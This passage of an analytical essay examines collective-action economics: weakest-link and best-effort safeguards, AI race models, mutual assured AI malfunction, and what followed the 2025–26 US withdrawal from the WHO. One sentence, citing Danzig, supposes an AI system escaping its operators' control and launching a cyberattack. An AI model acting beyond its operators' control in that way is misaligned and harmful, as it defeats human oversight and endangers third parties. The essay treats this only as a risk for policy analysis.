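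The economists van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested a similar game with real money. Groups of 14 to 16 people each chose an effort from 1 to 7, usually for ten rounds, without talking to one another. After each round they learned the lowest effort in the group. Each player earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

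Everyone therefore earned 1.30 if they all chose 7 and 0.70 if they all chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 0.10.

Crawford reports that 31 percent of the players in these large groups began at 7 and only 2 percent at 1. Even so, the groups drifted towards 1. When the same people played in pairs, with a new partner each round, their efforts showed little or no trend. The players in the large groups were protecting themselves in case somebody else chose a low number, and unlike free-riders, they did not gain from the drift.

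The ban on talking made this harder than diplomacy, where governments can negotiate, inspect one another and publish the results. Acting in turn may also help. Varian shows that when two parties do so under the weakest-link rule, they reach the highest level that both are willing to support. The first can safely commit to that level because the second will match it. A large country might therefore help by making its own precautions visible, even before it pays anyone else.

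Another way to provide assurance is to charge people to join. In a later experiment by the same economists, payoffs depended on the middle effort in a group of nine instead of the lowest. All six groups settled below the best outcome. When eighteen people had to bid for the nine places, all eight groups reached the best outcome within five rounds, perhaps because a high bid showed that a player expected the group to do well.

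But assurance is not always enough. Barrett points out that the last country with a disease may find that elimination costs more than the country gains, even when every other country has already eliminated the disease. Immunity in the other countries already gives it some protection, and it has no reason to consider how eradication would benefit them. The other countries then have to pay or compel it to act, and the WHO has no power to punish states.

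### Which rules apply to AI safety

In 2016, AI Impacts applied Barrett's scheme to "friendly AI", meaning a safe AI, far more capable than humans, that serves all of humanity. It considered a future in which governments lead AI development, though companies led it then and still do. It classed the technical work of making such an AI safe as best effort, like asteroid defence, and expected governments to make a substantial attempt at it if they weren't racing. It considered mutual restraint harder, since governments would be tempted to race and to keep the benefits for themselves. One possible model for restraint was the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945.

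The main current treatment is by Blomquist and colleagues, who divide AI safety among Hirshleifer's three rules. Breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program does what it should, follow the best-effort rule. Basic safety and monitoring in every country that develops or uses AI follow the weakest-link rule. Shared standards for assessing safety depend on the total effort and need wide participation, because developers might otherwise move to countries with looser rules.

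Published research fits the best-effort rule well because once one group discovers a method, everyone else can use it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) identifies "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest. But a method protects people only where developers use it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. This suggests that discovering new methods is currently less of a bottleneck for AI safety than getting every developer to adopt existing ones.

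Securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, is closer to a weakest-link safeguard. Barrett put securing nuclear materials in that category, and weights are similar because one theft can undo everyone else's precautions. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so a thief will look for the least secure place that stores them. The comparison holds only among models of similar ability, because poor security around an outdated model doesn't cancel out good security around a much stronger one.

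Safe deployment resembles the case of the eleven laboratories, since each careless developer or user adds to the total risk. The riskiest participant may be in a rich country, as the Medicare breach showed. If the largest country is home to the riskiest developers, it can greatly reduce the danger by regulating them, without paying anyone else.

Restraint in racing is the hardest to classify because its classification depends on what the racers want. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) treats AI development as a prisoner's dilemma only if each developer does better by going ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. If a developer would rather hold back as long as the others do, the problem is one of assurance, and reliable monitoring might be enough. In either case, a developer that holds back alone may achieve little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard,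 and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a formal model of three racing companies in which one company's restraint reduces risk much less than a rule that binds all three.

Some AI problems involve less conflict than this. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) gives common AI platforms as an example of coordination, where each developer's interests mostly match the group's.

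### Is AI safety a global public good?

Several groups have applied the term "global public good" to different aspects of AI safety. In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice called for the world to recognise AI safety as a global public good, and concentrated on technical safety measures and verification. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy experts signed that month, emphasised scientific understanding of AI. A Chinese report from July 2024 emphasised the ability to govern it. These goods also depend on countries' efforts in different ways, since a discovery made in one country can inform the whole world, while a competent regulator there can't supervise developers everywhere.

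Blomquist and colleagues, who compare these statements, see three difficulties with the idea, one of which is that it may dilute responsibility. Most of the risk may come from a handful of countries, and treating safety as a task for the whole world could help their governments and companies avoid blame. But a shared task is compatible with holding individual parties responsible. Varian shows that courts can encourage the best level of care under the weakest-link rule by setting a standard and making those who fall below it pay for the damage.

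Some safety work also makes AI more capable, so sharing it can help rivals. Countries can share incident response plans, shutdown mechanisms and many tests without helping a rival much. Research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and on supervising very capable systems is harder to separate from general AI progress. A government may therefore keep a safety advance secret even though sharing it would reduce its own risk from foreign accidents. Companies can also describe ordinary product improvements as safety work, known as "safety-washing".

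The third difficulty is fairness to poorer countries, which had little say in how AI developed and may see safety requirements as an obstacle to using it. Developing countries had a similar worry about limits on emissions, which the UN climate convention addressed with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". For weakest-link safeguards, helping countries with little money or expertise meet a minimum standard is both fair and in richer countries' own interest, because those countries find the standard hardest to meet.

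A more basic objection is that AI safety is largely a private good, because developers bear much of the harm from their own accidents. A company whose product fails can lose customers, face lawsuits and attract regulation. The talk *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem* treats these as the usual incentives to make products safe. Safety becomes a collective problem when these incentives are too weak, for example because buyers can't tell how safe a product is.

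The objection is strongest when failures quickly and visibly harm paying customers. It is weaker when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, or when the harm falls on a third party, such as someone whose face appears in a fake intimate image.

Even harm to the AI industry is partly shared among developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares a possible AI disaster to Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear accident, and warns that it could turn the public against every developer. Each company would benefit from preventing such a disaster, but each can leave its competitors to pay for prevention.

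Even a developer with a lot to lose can take too little care. Suppose an accident would cost the developer 1 billion dollars and everyone else 9 billion, and a precaution costing 20 million would make it one percentage point less likely. The precaution is worth 100 million dollars to the world but only 10 million to the developer, who would do better to skip it.

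## How the largest country's choices change what others contribute

In the warning fund example, a large country with a stake of 40 pays for everything, and twelve small countries with stakes of 5 each pay nothing. The example assumes that the large country's stake is fixed and that it pays only what serves its own interest. But a government can also shield its own population, try to outpace its rivals, give more than its own interest requires, or attach conditions to its money. Each of these choices changes what other countries have reason to do.

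### Protecting only oneself

A country that protects itself by other means has a smaller stake in the joint safeguard. Suppose the large country builds a stockpile of drugs that would prevent three-quarters of the harm an epidemic could do to it. Its stake in the warning network falls from 40 to 10, and it now stops paying once total contributions reach 10. The small countries still pay nothing, because at that total another unit is worth only 0.5 to each of them.

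As a result, each of the twelve small countries loses about 6.9, or 83 in total, and the large country takes none of this loss into account. The best total also falls, from 100 to 70, because there is less left to protect. But the actual total falls faster, from 40 percent of the best total to 14 percent.

The damage depends on how contributions combine. In the laboratory inspections, the large country would do 10 inspections instead of 40, and the total would fall from 100 to 70. Under the weakest-link rule, the large country's own level would stay at 5, but it would lose its reason to help the small countries, because raising everyone to 7.7 would still cost it about 9.2 and would now bring it only 4.3.

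The example applies to defences that prevent the harm without reducing the hazard, as these drugs do, but not to vaccines that stop transmission.

### Why superiority does not prevent accidents

Danzig's report for CNAS accepts that technological superiority strengthens deterrence, but argues that deterrence does not prevent accidents. Deterrence works by changing what an enemy decides to do, and a laboratory that lets a virus escape by accident has not made a decision that the threat of an American response could change.

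Danzig then argued that pursuing superiority makes accidents more likely. New technologies almost always spread soon after somebody invents them, so an American advance also puts destructive power into other hands. The new owners will probably have lower safety standards than the United States and less money to meet them. There will also be more systems, interacting in more complicated ways. Danzig doubted that anyone could estimate the resulting risks reliably, and he thought that keeping "humans in the loop" would help little, and less over time. He advised the military to plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks, and to design systems that fail less badly and recover more easily.

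This is not an argument for giving up superiority, which Danzig has never advocated. In a July 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he urged the American military to adopt AI much faster, because the first country to use it to find software flaws can repair its own systems before others are ready to attack them. He called this advantage "significant but perishable" and mentioned the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi as fast followers. He also warned that even with superiority, if an opponent's AI system launched a cyberattack, the United States might be unable to tell whether the opponent had ordered it or lost control of the system.

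The argument's weak point is the comparison it implies. If rivals would have developed the technology anyway, American restraint would not keep it out of careless hands and would only delay when the United States gets it. Whether a lead makes the world safer then depends on how rivals respond.

### When a bigger lead makes a race safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

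A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up has to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it can expect s × (1 − e). Staying behind is the better choice as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader can afford a safety level of

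s = Δ/e

or full safety if Δ is larger than e. With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.25, which means a 75 percent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.6 brings the chance of disaster down to 25 percent.

In this model, a bigger lead is safer because the leader can take more precautions and still win. Having more teams generally increases the risk and, more surprisingly, so does having more knowledge. The figures below use Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2.

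| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. A leader that knows it has a close rival can.

In the model, however, teams decide only once, and the team with the highest score always wins. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, let two states race over many periods. In each period, a state may learn more about the technology, and it chooses whether to wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win but also to cause a disaster. At the highest of three levels of knowledge, the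 technology is safe and always works. The winner gets a payoff of 0 and the loser gets −e, but both get −1 if there is a disaster.

Here a lead can be safer or more dangerous than a tie, depending mostly on enmity and on how well the laggard's current technology works. If enmity is high and the technology works well, the laggard gambles on a version it barely understands, since this is its best chance of winning. A tie would be safer, because the laggard could then get the same performance from a version it understood better. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard prefers to wait, and the lead is safer. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace, in which runners are most tempted to take a short cut when they are behind but still have a chance.

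In their model, safety research can also backfire. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, neither ever does so before the technology is fully safe. Research that reduced the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore raise the overall danger by making recklessness more attractive. Larger improvements avoid this problem, because at some point the technology is safe enough even if states use it recklessly.

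Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, returned to the simpler set-up of Armstrong and colleagues but added luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m measures how decisive the race is. With a score 0.2 higher than its rival's, a state wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, and 88 percent of the time if m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety buys a large increase in the chance of winning.

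Luck also changes whether knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race safer. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are close. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. They use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate how openness can be safer. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. One race can't confirm a model, but this one shows that a leading country can rush because it believes it is behind.

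Their most relevant result for joint safeguards concerns races in which the loser's carelessness matters too, for example because both sides run dangerous tests. Each state's precautions then partly protect its rival, so each free-rides on the other's precautions and takes fewer itself. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both states' precautions count equally, each chooses only 55 percent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions counted (unless it was already at the maximum).

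The three models differ on the effects of a lead, but in all of them reducing enmity never makes the race more dangerous. They also take capabilities as given, so none describes a policy of seeking superiority, which might increase both the lead and the rival's enmity. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead of 0.4 supports a safety level of 0.8 if enmity is 0.5. If the leader extends its lead to 0.5 through a campaign that raises enmity to 1, the safety level falls to 0.5.

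### Deterring a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes another way to stop a race. A state that makes a bid for AI dominance endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of the system, so they can threaten to sabotage the project, from a cyberattack to a strike on its data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argues that the leading states are already in it. To keep it stable, the paper recommends clear rules about escalation, data centres far from cities, and transparency about what happens inside them.

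Danzig's objection to deterrence applies only partly here. The threat of sabotage is meant to discourage racing, and fewer reckless projects would mean fewer accidents. But it does little to prevent accidents in projects too small or ordinary to provoke sabotage. It also depends on rivals interpreting events correctly, which they might not do in the case Danzig described in his ChinaTalk interview, where nobody can tell an accident from an attack.

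Sabotage looks like a best-effort safeguard, since one capable state can stop a project while everyone else free-rides. But the arrangements that would keep sabotage from starting a war need at least two participants. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the problems that have no purely technical solution. The strategy replaces an agreement to build safely with an agreement about when to attack, and I am not sure the second is easier to get.

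### Giving without conditions

Crowding out is the fall in other countries' contributions when one country contributes more. In the warning fund, the large country's first 5 units only replace what the small countries would have paid without it. The next 35 all add to the total, because the small countries are by then contributing nothing. If the large country paid 60 instead of 40, the small countries would together gain about 24, and the large country would lose just under 4 on net.

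Crowding out matters more when other countries are already paying. In the example with incomes of 50, 40 and 25, the richest country pays 20, but the total is only about 5.7 higher than it would be without that country. Buchholz and Sandler (2016), in *Successful Leadership in Global Public Good Provision*, call this the normal result in the standard theory and quote economist Hans-Werner Sinn's phrase for it, "grabbing from the collection box".

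A country can even use going first to give less. If a country with a stake of 30 joins the warning fund and all countries decide at the same time, the one with a stake of 40 pays 40 and gains 108. But if it can commit itself to paying nothing before the others decide, the second country pays 30 and the first gains 136, while the total falls from 40 to 30. If the next-largest stake were only 5, the same commitment would leave the large country with a gain of 64, so it would do better to pay. The largest country can therefore try to shift the cost to another country with a nearly equal stake, but not when its own stake is far larger than any other.

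The Norwegian economist Michael Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, studied a country that cuts its emissions by more than its own interest requires, perhaps to set an example. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, restates the model. Country i gains B(q) from the total reduction q and pays C(qᵢ) for its own. When the other countries do one unit more, it changes its own reduction by

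B″ / (C″ − B″)

where B″ and C″ are the rates at which the marginal benefit and marginal cost change. Since B″ is negative and C″ positive, the answer lies between −1 and 0, so other countries cancel some of the extra effort but never all of it. If the marginal benefit falls as fast as the marginal cost rises, they cancel half.

The outcome can be worse if negotiations follow. A country that acts first can then end up with a smaller total reduction than if it had waited, because it has changed what the others would get without a deal. Suppose country A values each unit of reduction at 32 and country B values it at 16. Reducing by q units costs 8q² in A but only q²/2 in B. Without a deal, A reduces by 2 units and B by 16.

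A common way to predict a bargain is to find the deal that maximises the product of the two countries' gains from it. In this deal, A contributes 6 and B contributes 24, for a total of 30, and B's payoff rises from 160 to 192. Now suppose A raises its contribution to 6 before the talks begin. B then gets 224 without contributing any more, so it will reject a deal that gives it 192. In the new bargain, A contributes about 7.6 and B about 21.7, for a total of 29.3.

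The loss is small in this example, and many other numbers would give an increase instead. The loss also disappears if the countries can pay each other, because they would then agree on the cheapest way to reach the best total, with A doing 3 and B doing 48. A's early generosity would only affect how much money changed hands. Hoel's result is therefore more a reason to combine leadership with payments than a reason to avoid leadership.

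Brandt found one situation in which acting first encourages others. If countries have similar costs and one discovers that its own are low, it can prove this by making large reductions that would otherwise be too expensive. Other countries then learn that reductions are cheap for them as well. Brandt warns that the country that moves first is usually the one with the highest hopes for how others will respond, so it is likely to be disappointed. A leader can also develop technology that makes contributing cheaper. *Advantageous Leadership in Public Good Provision* (2017), a CESifo working paper, shows that leading need not reduce total contributions if it gives the leader a reason to adopt such technology.

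### Giving with conditions

If the large country offers to pay seven-eighths of every unit in the warning fund, each unit costs the small countries 1/8. They keep buying until 5/G equals 1/8, at a total of 40. The small countries together pay 5 and the large country pays 35, which is 5 less than it paid before for the same network.

The offer shifts some of the cost but doesn't raise the total, and a more generous offer would not be in the large country's interest. Whatever share it offers, the small countries spend a total of 5, so the large country pays for the rest of any increase itself. It does best by stopping at 40, as it did when it paid alone. Each small country still ignores the benefit to the other eleven.

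An offer that depends on every small country accepting works better. The large country could promise to contribute 52 if every small country contributes 4, but only its usual 40 if any refuses. The fallback is credible because the large country would choose 40 anyway, and each small country gains slightly by accepting if the others accept too.

| What the large country does | It pays | The small countries pay together | Total |
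|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Protects itself, so that its stake falls to 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Pays what suits it | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Pays seven-eighths of each unit | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Gives 20 more, without conditions | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Pays 52 if each small country pays 4 | 52 | 48 | 100 |

The last offer turns free-riding into an assurance problem, in which each country is willing to contribute if it trusts the others to do so. One stubborn government can block the deal, and the others know that the large country might then be tempted to go ahead anyway. If the deal required eleven acceptances instead of twelve, no single government could block it, but every small country would hope to be the one that doesn't pay.

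### What people do when somebody else gives

All these calculations assume that countries care only about what they get, but experiments suggest that many people don't behave like that. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A token was worth 1 to a student who kept it, while a token put into the common project paid 0.4 to every member of the group. Each student therefore earned the most by keeping everything, although the group did best if everyone gave everything.

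The students filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. The table determined the actual contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group, so the students had a reason to fill it in honestly. About a third of them wrote zero throughout. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more.

This seems to favour leadership by example, since a generous leader would raise the contributions of half of the others. But Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, found that many people want to give somewhat less than the others do, which explains why contributions fall when people play repeatedly. If everyone gives 80 percent of what the others gave in the previous round, an average of 10 tokens shrinks to 1.3 after nine rounds, even though nobody free-rides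 completely.

Güth, Levati, Sutter and van der Heijden tested leadership in 2007 by letting one member of a group contribute before the rest. Groups with a leader contributed more than groups without one, and the increase was larger when the leader could also exclude members. When groups had to decide whether to have a leader, only a minority managed to appoint one.

Applying this to governments takes some caution. The students had equal stakes and spent their own winnings, while a finance minister spends taxes and has to explain to voters why other countries pay less. The difference in stakes matters in particular because a 2011 study by Nosenzo and Sefton, cited by Buchholz and Sandler, found that moving first is more likely to turn out badly when the first mover values the good most, as the largest country does. But governments can talk, sign treaties and watch one another for decades,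 which should make conditional cooperation easier than among strangers in a laboratory.

The mix of types matters as well. A fund can survive if a third of its members pay nothing, but a weakest-link safeguard can't.

If a large country leaves, the standard theory predicts that the others will contribute more to replace some of what they have lost. The experiments suggest that conditional cooperators would instead take its departure as a reason to contribute less.

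### The American case for acting alone

The Trump administration has defended its departures from joint efforts with arguments about fairness, sovereignty, performance and technological leadership. The models support parts of all four arguments.

In its order of 20 January 2025 to leave the WHO, the United States objected to "unfairly onerous payments" and noted that China, with 1.4 billion people, contributed nearly 90 percent less. The bill in the warning fund is split even more unequally, yet the large country still loses by leaving, so an unequal bill alone doesn't justify leaving. The comparison with China is the stronger part of the argument, because leaving could be profitable if another country had a stake of 30 and would pay when the United States stopped. Leaving is therefore a bet that China sees its stake that way and will spend the money on the same safeguard.

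In July 2025 the United States rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations, the treaty on outbreaks, mainly on grounds of sovereignty. The secretaries of state and health said they would not accept international policies that infringed on Americans' speech, privacy or personal liberties. At the United Nations that September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, similarly rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies.

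The models leave out this cost. In the warning fund, leaving would make sense only if the cost exceeded 43, the difference between leading and leaving. A country can also pay for laboratories without accepting anyone's authority. Sovereignty conflicts more directly with safeguards that consist of mutual commitments, since a government that refuses to be bound by them can hardly expect its rivals to accept them.

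The WHO order also blamed the organisation for mishandling COVID-19, failing to reform and giving in to political pressure from its members. If half of every payment were wasted, a large country would get half the network for its money, and everyone else would suffer too. That would be a good reason to use another channel or make payment depend on reform, but a reason to stop paying only if no channel works. The administration's *America First Global Health Strategy*, published in September 2025, partly follows this logic. It complained that only about 40 percent of American health aid went to frontline supplies and health workers, and proposed agreements requiring individual countries to increase their own health spending. This resembles the offer to pay seven-eighths, and it might work well for laboratories in poor countries. However, separate bilateral deals do not assure each country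 that all the others are contributing.

Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". That July, the administration's AI Action Plan set a goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The underlying claim is that the world is safer if the United States develops advanced AI first, with rivals too far behind to matter.

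The race models allow for this, because a large lead makes room for precautions and a laggard with no real chance has little reason to gamble. But it only works if the leader uses some of its lead for safety. The Action Plan did include research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and tests of advanced models for national security risks, so it gave safety more weight than the speech in Paris did. The harder condition is that the rival must also stay careful. A government that announces it is seeking unchallenged dominance tells its competitors that losing will be very damaging for them, and in all three models that makes them less careful.

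## What happened after the United States stepped back in 2025 and 2026

The models give different predictions of how much other countries pay when the largest one stops paying. In the warning fund, the small countries replace one-eighth of the loss, while in the example with incomes of 50, 40 and 25, the others replace about 70 percent. The experiments with students suggest that some countries might even pay less than before.

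These predictions can now be compared with real cases. In 2025 and 2026 the United States left the WHO, withheld support from several joint projects on AI safety, and came within a day of letting its funding for the main catalogue of software flaws lapse. Other things changed at the same time, so none of the three cases is a clean test of the predictions.

### What the WHO lost

President Trump signed the order to leave the World Health Organization (WHO) on 20 January 2025, and the United States left on 22 January 2026, after the required year's notice. By then it had ended all its funding, recalled its staff from WHO offices and stopped taking part in technical working groups, according to *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, a fact sheet from the American health department (HHS). EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* reports that the Assembly,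 where WHO's members vote, suspended American voting rights for 2027 over unpaid dues.

The WHO's income comes mainly from assessed contributions, which are membership dues set by a formula for each country, and voluntary contributions, which donors often give for specific purposes. According to HHS, the United States has in recent years paid an average of about $111 million in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions, or $681 million a year. Allen's *‘WHO Is a Cheap Date,’ Expert Says of China’s $500 Million Pledge* (2025) cites UN figures with a lower total of $487 million for 2023, made up of $113 million in dues and $374 million in voluntary contributions. The higher average may include unusually large payments during the pandemic. The Express Tribune's *WHO receives over $170m in pledges by donor countries* puts the American share of WHO funding at about 18 percent.

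The WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026 and 2027 from 5.3 billion dollars to 4.2 billion. The 1.1 billion cut is close to two years of American contributions, which come to between 1.0 and 1.4 billion. This suggests that the other members mostly adjusted to the loss instead of replacing the money. But the 5.3 billion was a plan, not what the WHO had been spending, and other donors were also reducing their aid.

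Most of the savings came from cutting staff. The WHO had 9,401 employees in January 2025 and expected to have 2,371 fewer, about a quarter, by June 2026. It also merged 76 headquarters departments into 34. These figures come from *一毛未付？美退出WHO 北京喊捐159億兌現多少竟成謎* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

Money from other countries would not automatically bring back the American specialists who sat on WHO committees. India tried to eliminate smallpox on its own and failed, which showed how much a campaign can depend on expertise. The American government says it will keep detecting and fighting outbreaks by working directly with partners. The WHO answered that the decision to withdraw "makes both the United States and the world less safe" (statement reproduced in HIFA's *WHO statement on notification of withdrawal of the United States*, 2026).

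### How much the others replaced

On 20 May 2025, four months after Trump's order, the WHO's members approved a 20 percent increase in dues, and several donors promised extra money. The table below generously assumes that China's whole pledge is new money and that the WHO spends all the other pledges within its two-year budget.

| Source | Announced | Million dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Higher dues | 20 percent more from members | 90 |
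| China | 500 million over five years | 100 |
| Other pledges made that day | More than 170 million | 85 |
| Total | | 275 |

The total is 40 percent of the loss using HHS's figures and 56 percent using the 2023 figures. Counting only the other pledges lowers the share to between 12 and 17 percent. Even that may be too high, because some of those donors would have given money anyway.

There are good reasons not to count the higher dues as a response to the US withdrawal. This was the second such increase, as WHO (2025) noted, and the members had agreed on the first before Trump returned to office. Both were part of a 2022 deal for dues to cover half of the base budget by 2030–31. To their credit, the members kept the deal when the largest payer left. But *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reported that the WHO was collecting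 only 70 percent of its dues and that more than 184 million dollars remained unpaid for 2025.

Dues are more useful than their size suggests because the WHO can spend them on anything. According to its financing report for 2025, the WHO was 210 million dollars short of its approved budget but 317 million short of what it needed to pay existing staff, mainly because donors had restricted most of the available money to particular purposes.

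The funding gap has narrowed a lot since then. eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal* put it at 1.7 billion dollars in May 2025. A year later, Sassmannshausen put it at 420 million, or 10 percent of the base budget, though Cyprus, speaking for the European Union, said 15 percent. The drop of almost 1.3 billion does not show that other donors replaced American money, because the WHO had already cut its budget and donors normally pay in over the course of a budget period.

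Private money also helped. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity, promised up to 58 million dollars by 2028, according to Fierce Pharma's *After WHO loses its top donor in US*. At around 15 million a year, though, this covers only 2 or 3 percent of what the United States used to give.

### China's pledge and Germany's cuts

Few specialists expected China to take over from the United States, though it seemed the country most able to. The Center for Global Development considered China unlikely to fill the main gaps because it supported the WHO mostly through dues. Health Policy Watch's *If US Pulls Out of WHO, Will Other Member States Step Up?* pointed out that Germany, Britain and the European Commission each gave more than China.

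China then promised the World Health Organization 500 million dollars over five years. The Chinese mission in Geneva explained that the sum included higher dues, some voluntary money and projects paid for through a Chinese development fund, as Bernama's *CHINA PLEDGES US$500M TO WORLD HEALTH ORGANISATION OVER NEXT 5 YEARS* (2025) reported. The table therefore counts some of the higher dues twice. Even if all the money were new, 100 million dollars a year would be only a fifth of the American contribution in 2023.

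Nobody outside the two organisations involved can tell how much of the 500 million China has paid. The WHO's announcement of the May 2025 pledges listed 80 million dollars from Switzerland, 13.5 million from Sweden and 6 million from Qatar, but marked the Chinese amount as still to be confirmed. Almost 17 months later, 自由時報 found no breakdown of the 500 million and no public record of payments matching it. China may still have paid some of it. It pays its WHO dues, and after the American exit it became the largest payer of dues for the first time. But its voluntary donations stayed low in 2025, according to Liu's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?*.

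China has shown more interest in leading the World Health Organization than in funding it. In October 2026 it nominated a health official, Song Li, for director-general, bringing the number of candidates to seven (Sassmannshausen, *China Confirms Song Li’s WHO Leadership Bid*, 2026). The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Words Without Money* (2026) describes a similar pattern across the United Nations, with Chinese diplomats praising multilateralism while China withholds contributions and supports budget cuts. So far, China has not replaced the funding that the United States used to provide.

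Germany is now the largest government contributor to the WHO, and it plans to give less. Sassmannshausen's *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (2026) describes the draft budget for 2027, which would cut the health ministry's international spending by 7.4 percent, to 106 million euros. Within that, the flexible fund that pays for voluntary WHO contributions would fall by 15.3 percent, to 47 million euros. Germany's dues would rise slightly, from 34.32 to 34.39 million euros.

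The standard theory is wrong about the direction of change here, since it predicts that the second-richest country will pay more when the richest stops paying. Germany is not generally short of money, as its total federal spending would grow by 5.9 percent, driven by defence. One possible explanation is that the United States has also made its allies less sure of its military protection. A country that has to replace American effort on two safeguards at once may spend its money on the one it considers more urgent. The models do not capture this because they treat one safeguard at a time.

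German ministers may be behaving like the conditional cooperators in the experiments. Argentina followed the United States out of the WHO. But both governments had their own reasons, and two countries are not enough to establish a pattern.

### The Pan American Health Organization

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the WHO's regional arm in the Americas, faces a slower version of the same problem. The United States provides half of its members' contributions. It remains a member but has not been paying in full, and it owed nearly 135 million dollars in fees going back to 2024, according to *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (Samantaroy, 2026). The president's budget request for 2027 would end the funding completely. Congress can still choose to fund PAHO, and more than 100 former officials from both parties have asked it to.

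PAHO has responded by cutting its next budget by 17 percent and its positions from 1,042 to about 869. Both cuts are much less than half, but other members did not necessarily cover the rest, because PAHO has other income and may still hope to receive the arrears.

The hope that the United States will resume paying could discourage other countries from replacing its contributions. If it left for good, they would at least know what they had to replace. While it stays without paying, each of them has a reason to wait, since Congress might restore the money next year and make a new contribution unnecessary.

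### What else changed

The United States continued to fund some global health work. In July 2026 it released 600 million dollars for Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, on condition that none of it reached the WHO, according to Astro Awani's *AS tegas tidak akan salur dana kepada WHO menerusi Gavi* (2026). Some of the funding the WHO lost may therefore go to other organizations.

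Other American decisions, which leaving the WHO did not require, made matters worse. The government closed USAID, its foreign aid agency, which cut off much of the money for clinics and disease control in poor countries. Liu cites a WHO estimate that aid cuts had deprived 53 million people in crises of access to healthcare. The White House office for pandemic preparedness had six staff when Trump took over and none by the end of June 2025, as a former leader of the office wrote in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*.

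The WHO also had problems that were not caused by donors leaving. Think Global Health's *WHO Elections* describes how members and donors had for years set up separate initiatives because they thought the WHO unable or unwilling to do certain jobs. The WHO was expected to coordinate the resulting system but did not control it. This makes it harder to estimate how much protection was lost when the WHO lost income, because other organisations may do some of its work, and some of that work may have been duplication.

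### Ebola in 2026

The first large emergency after the withdrawal was an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. It was already spreading when the World Health Assembly met in May 2026, and by late August Sassmannshausen was calling it the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak ever recorded.

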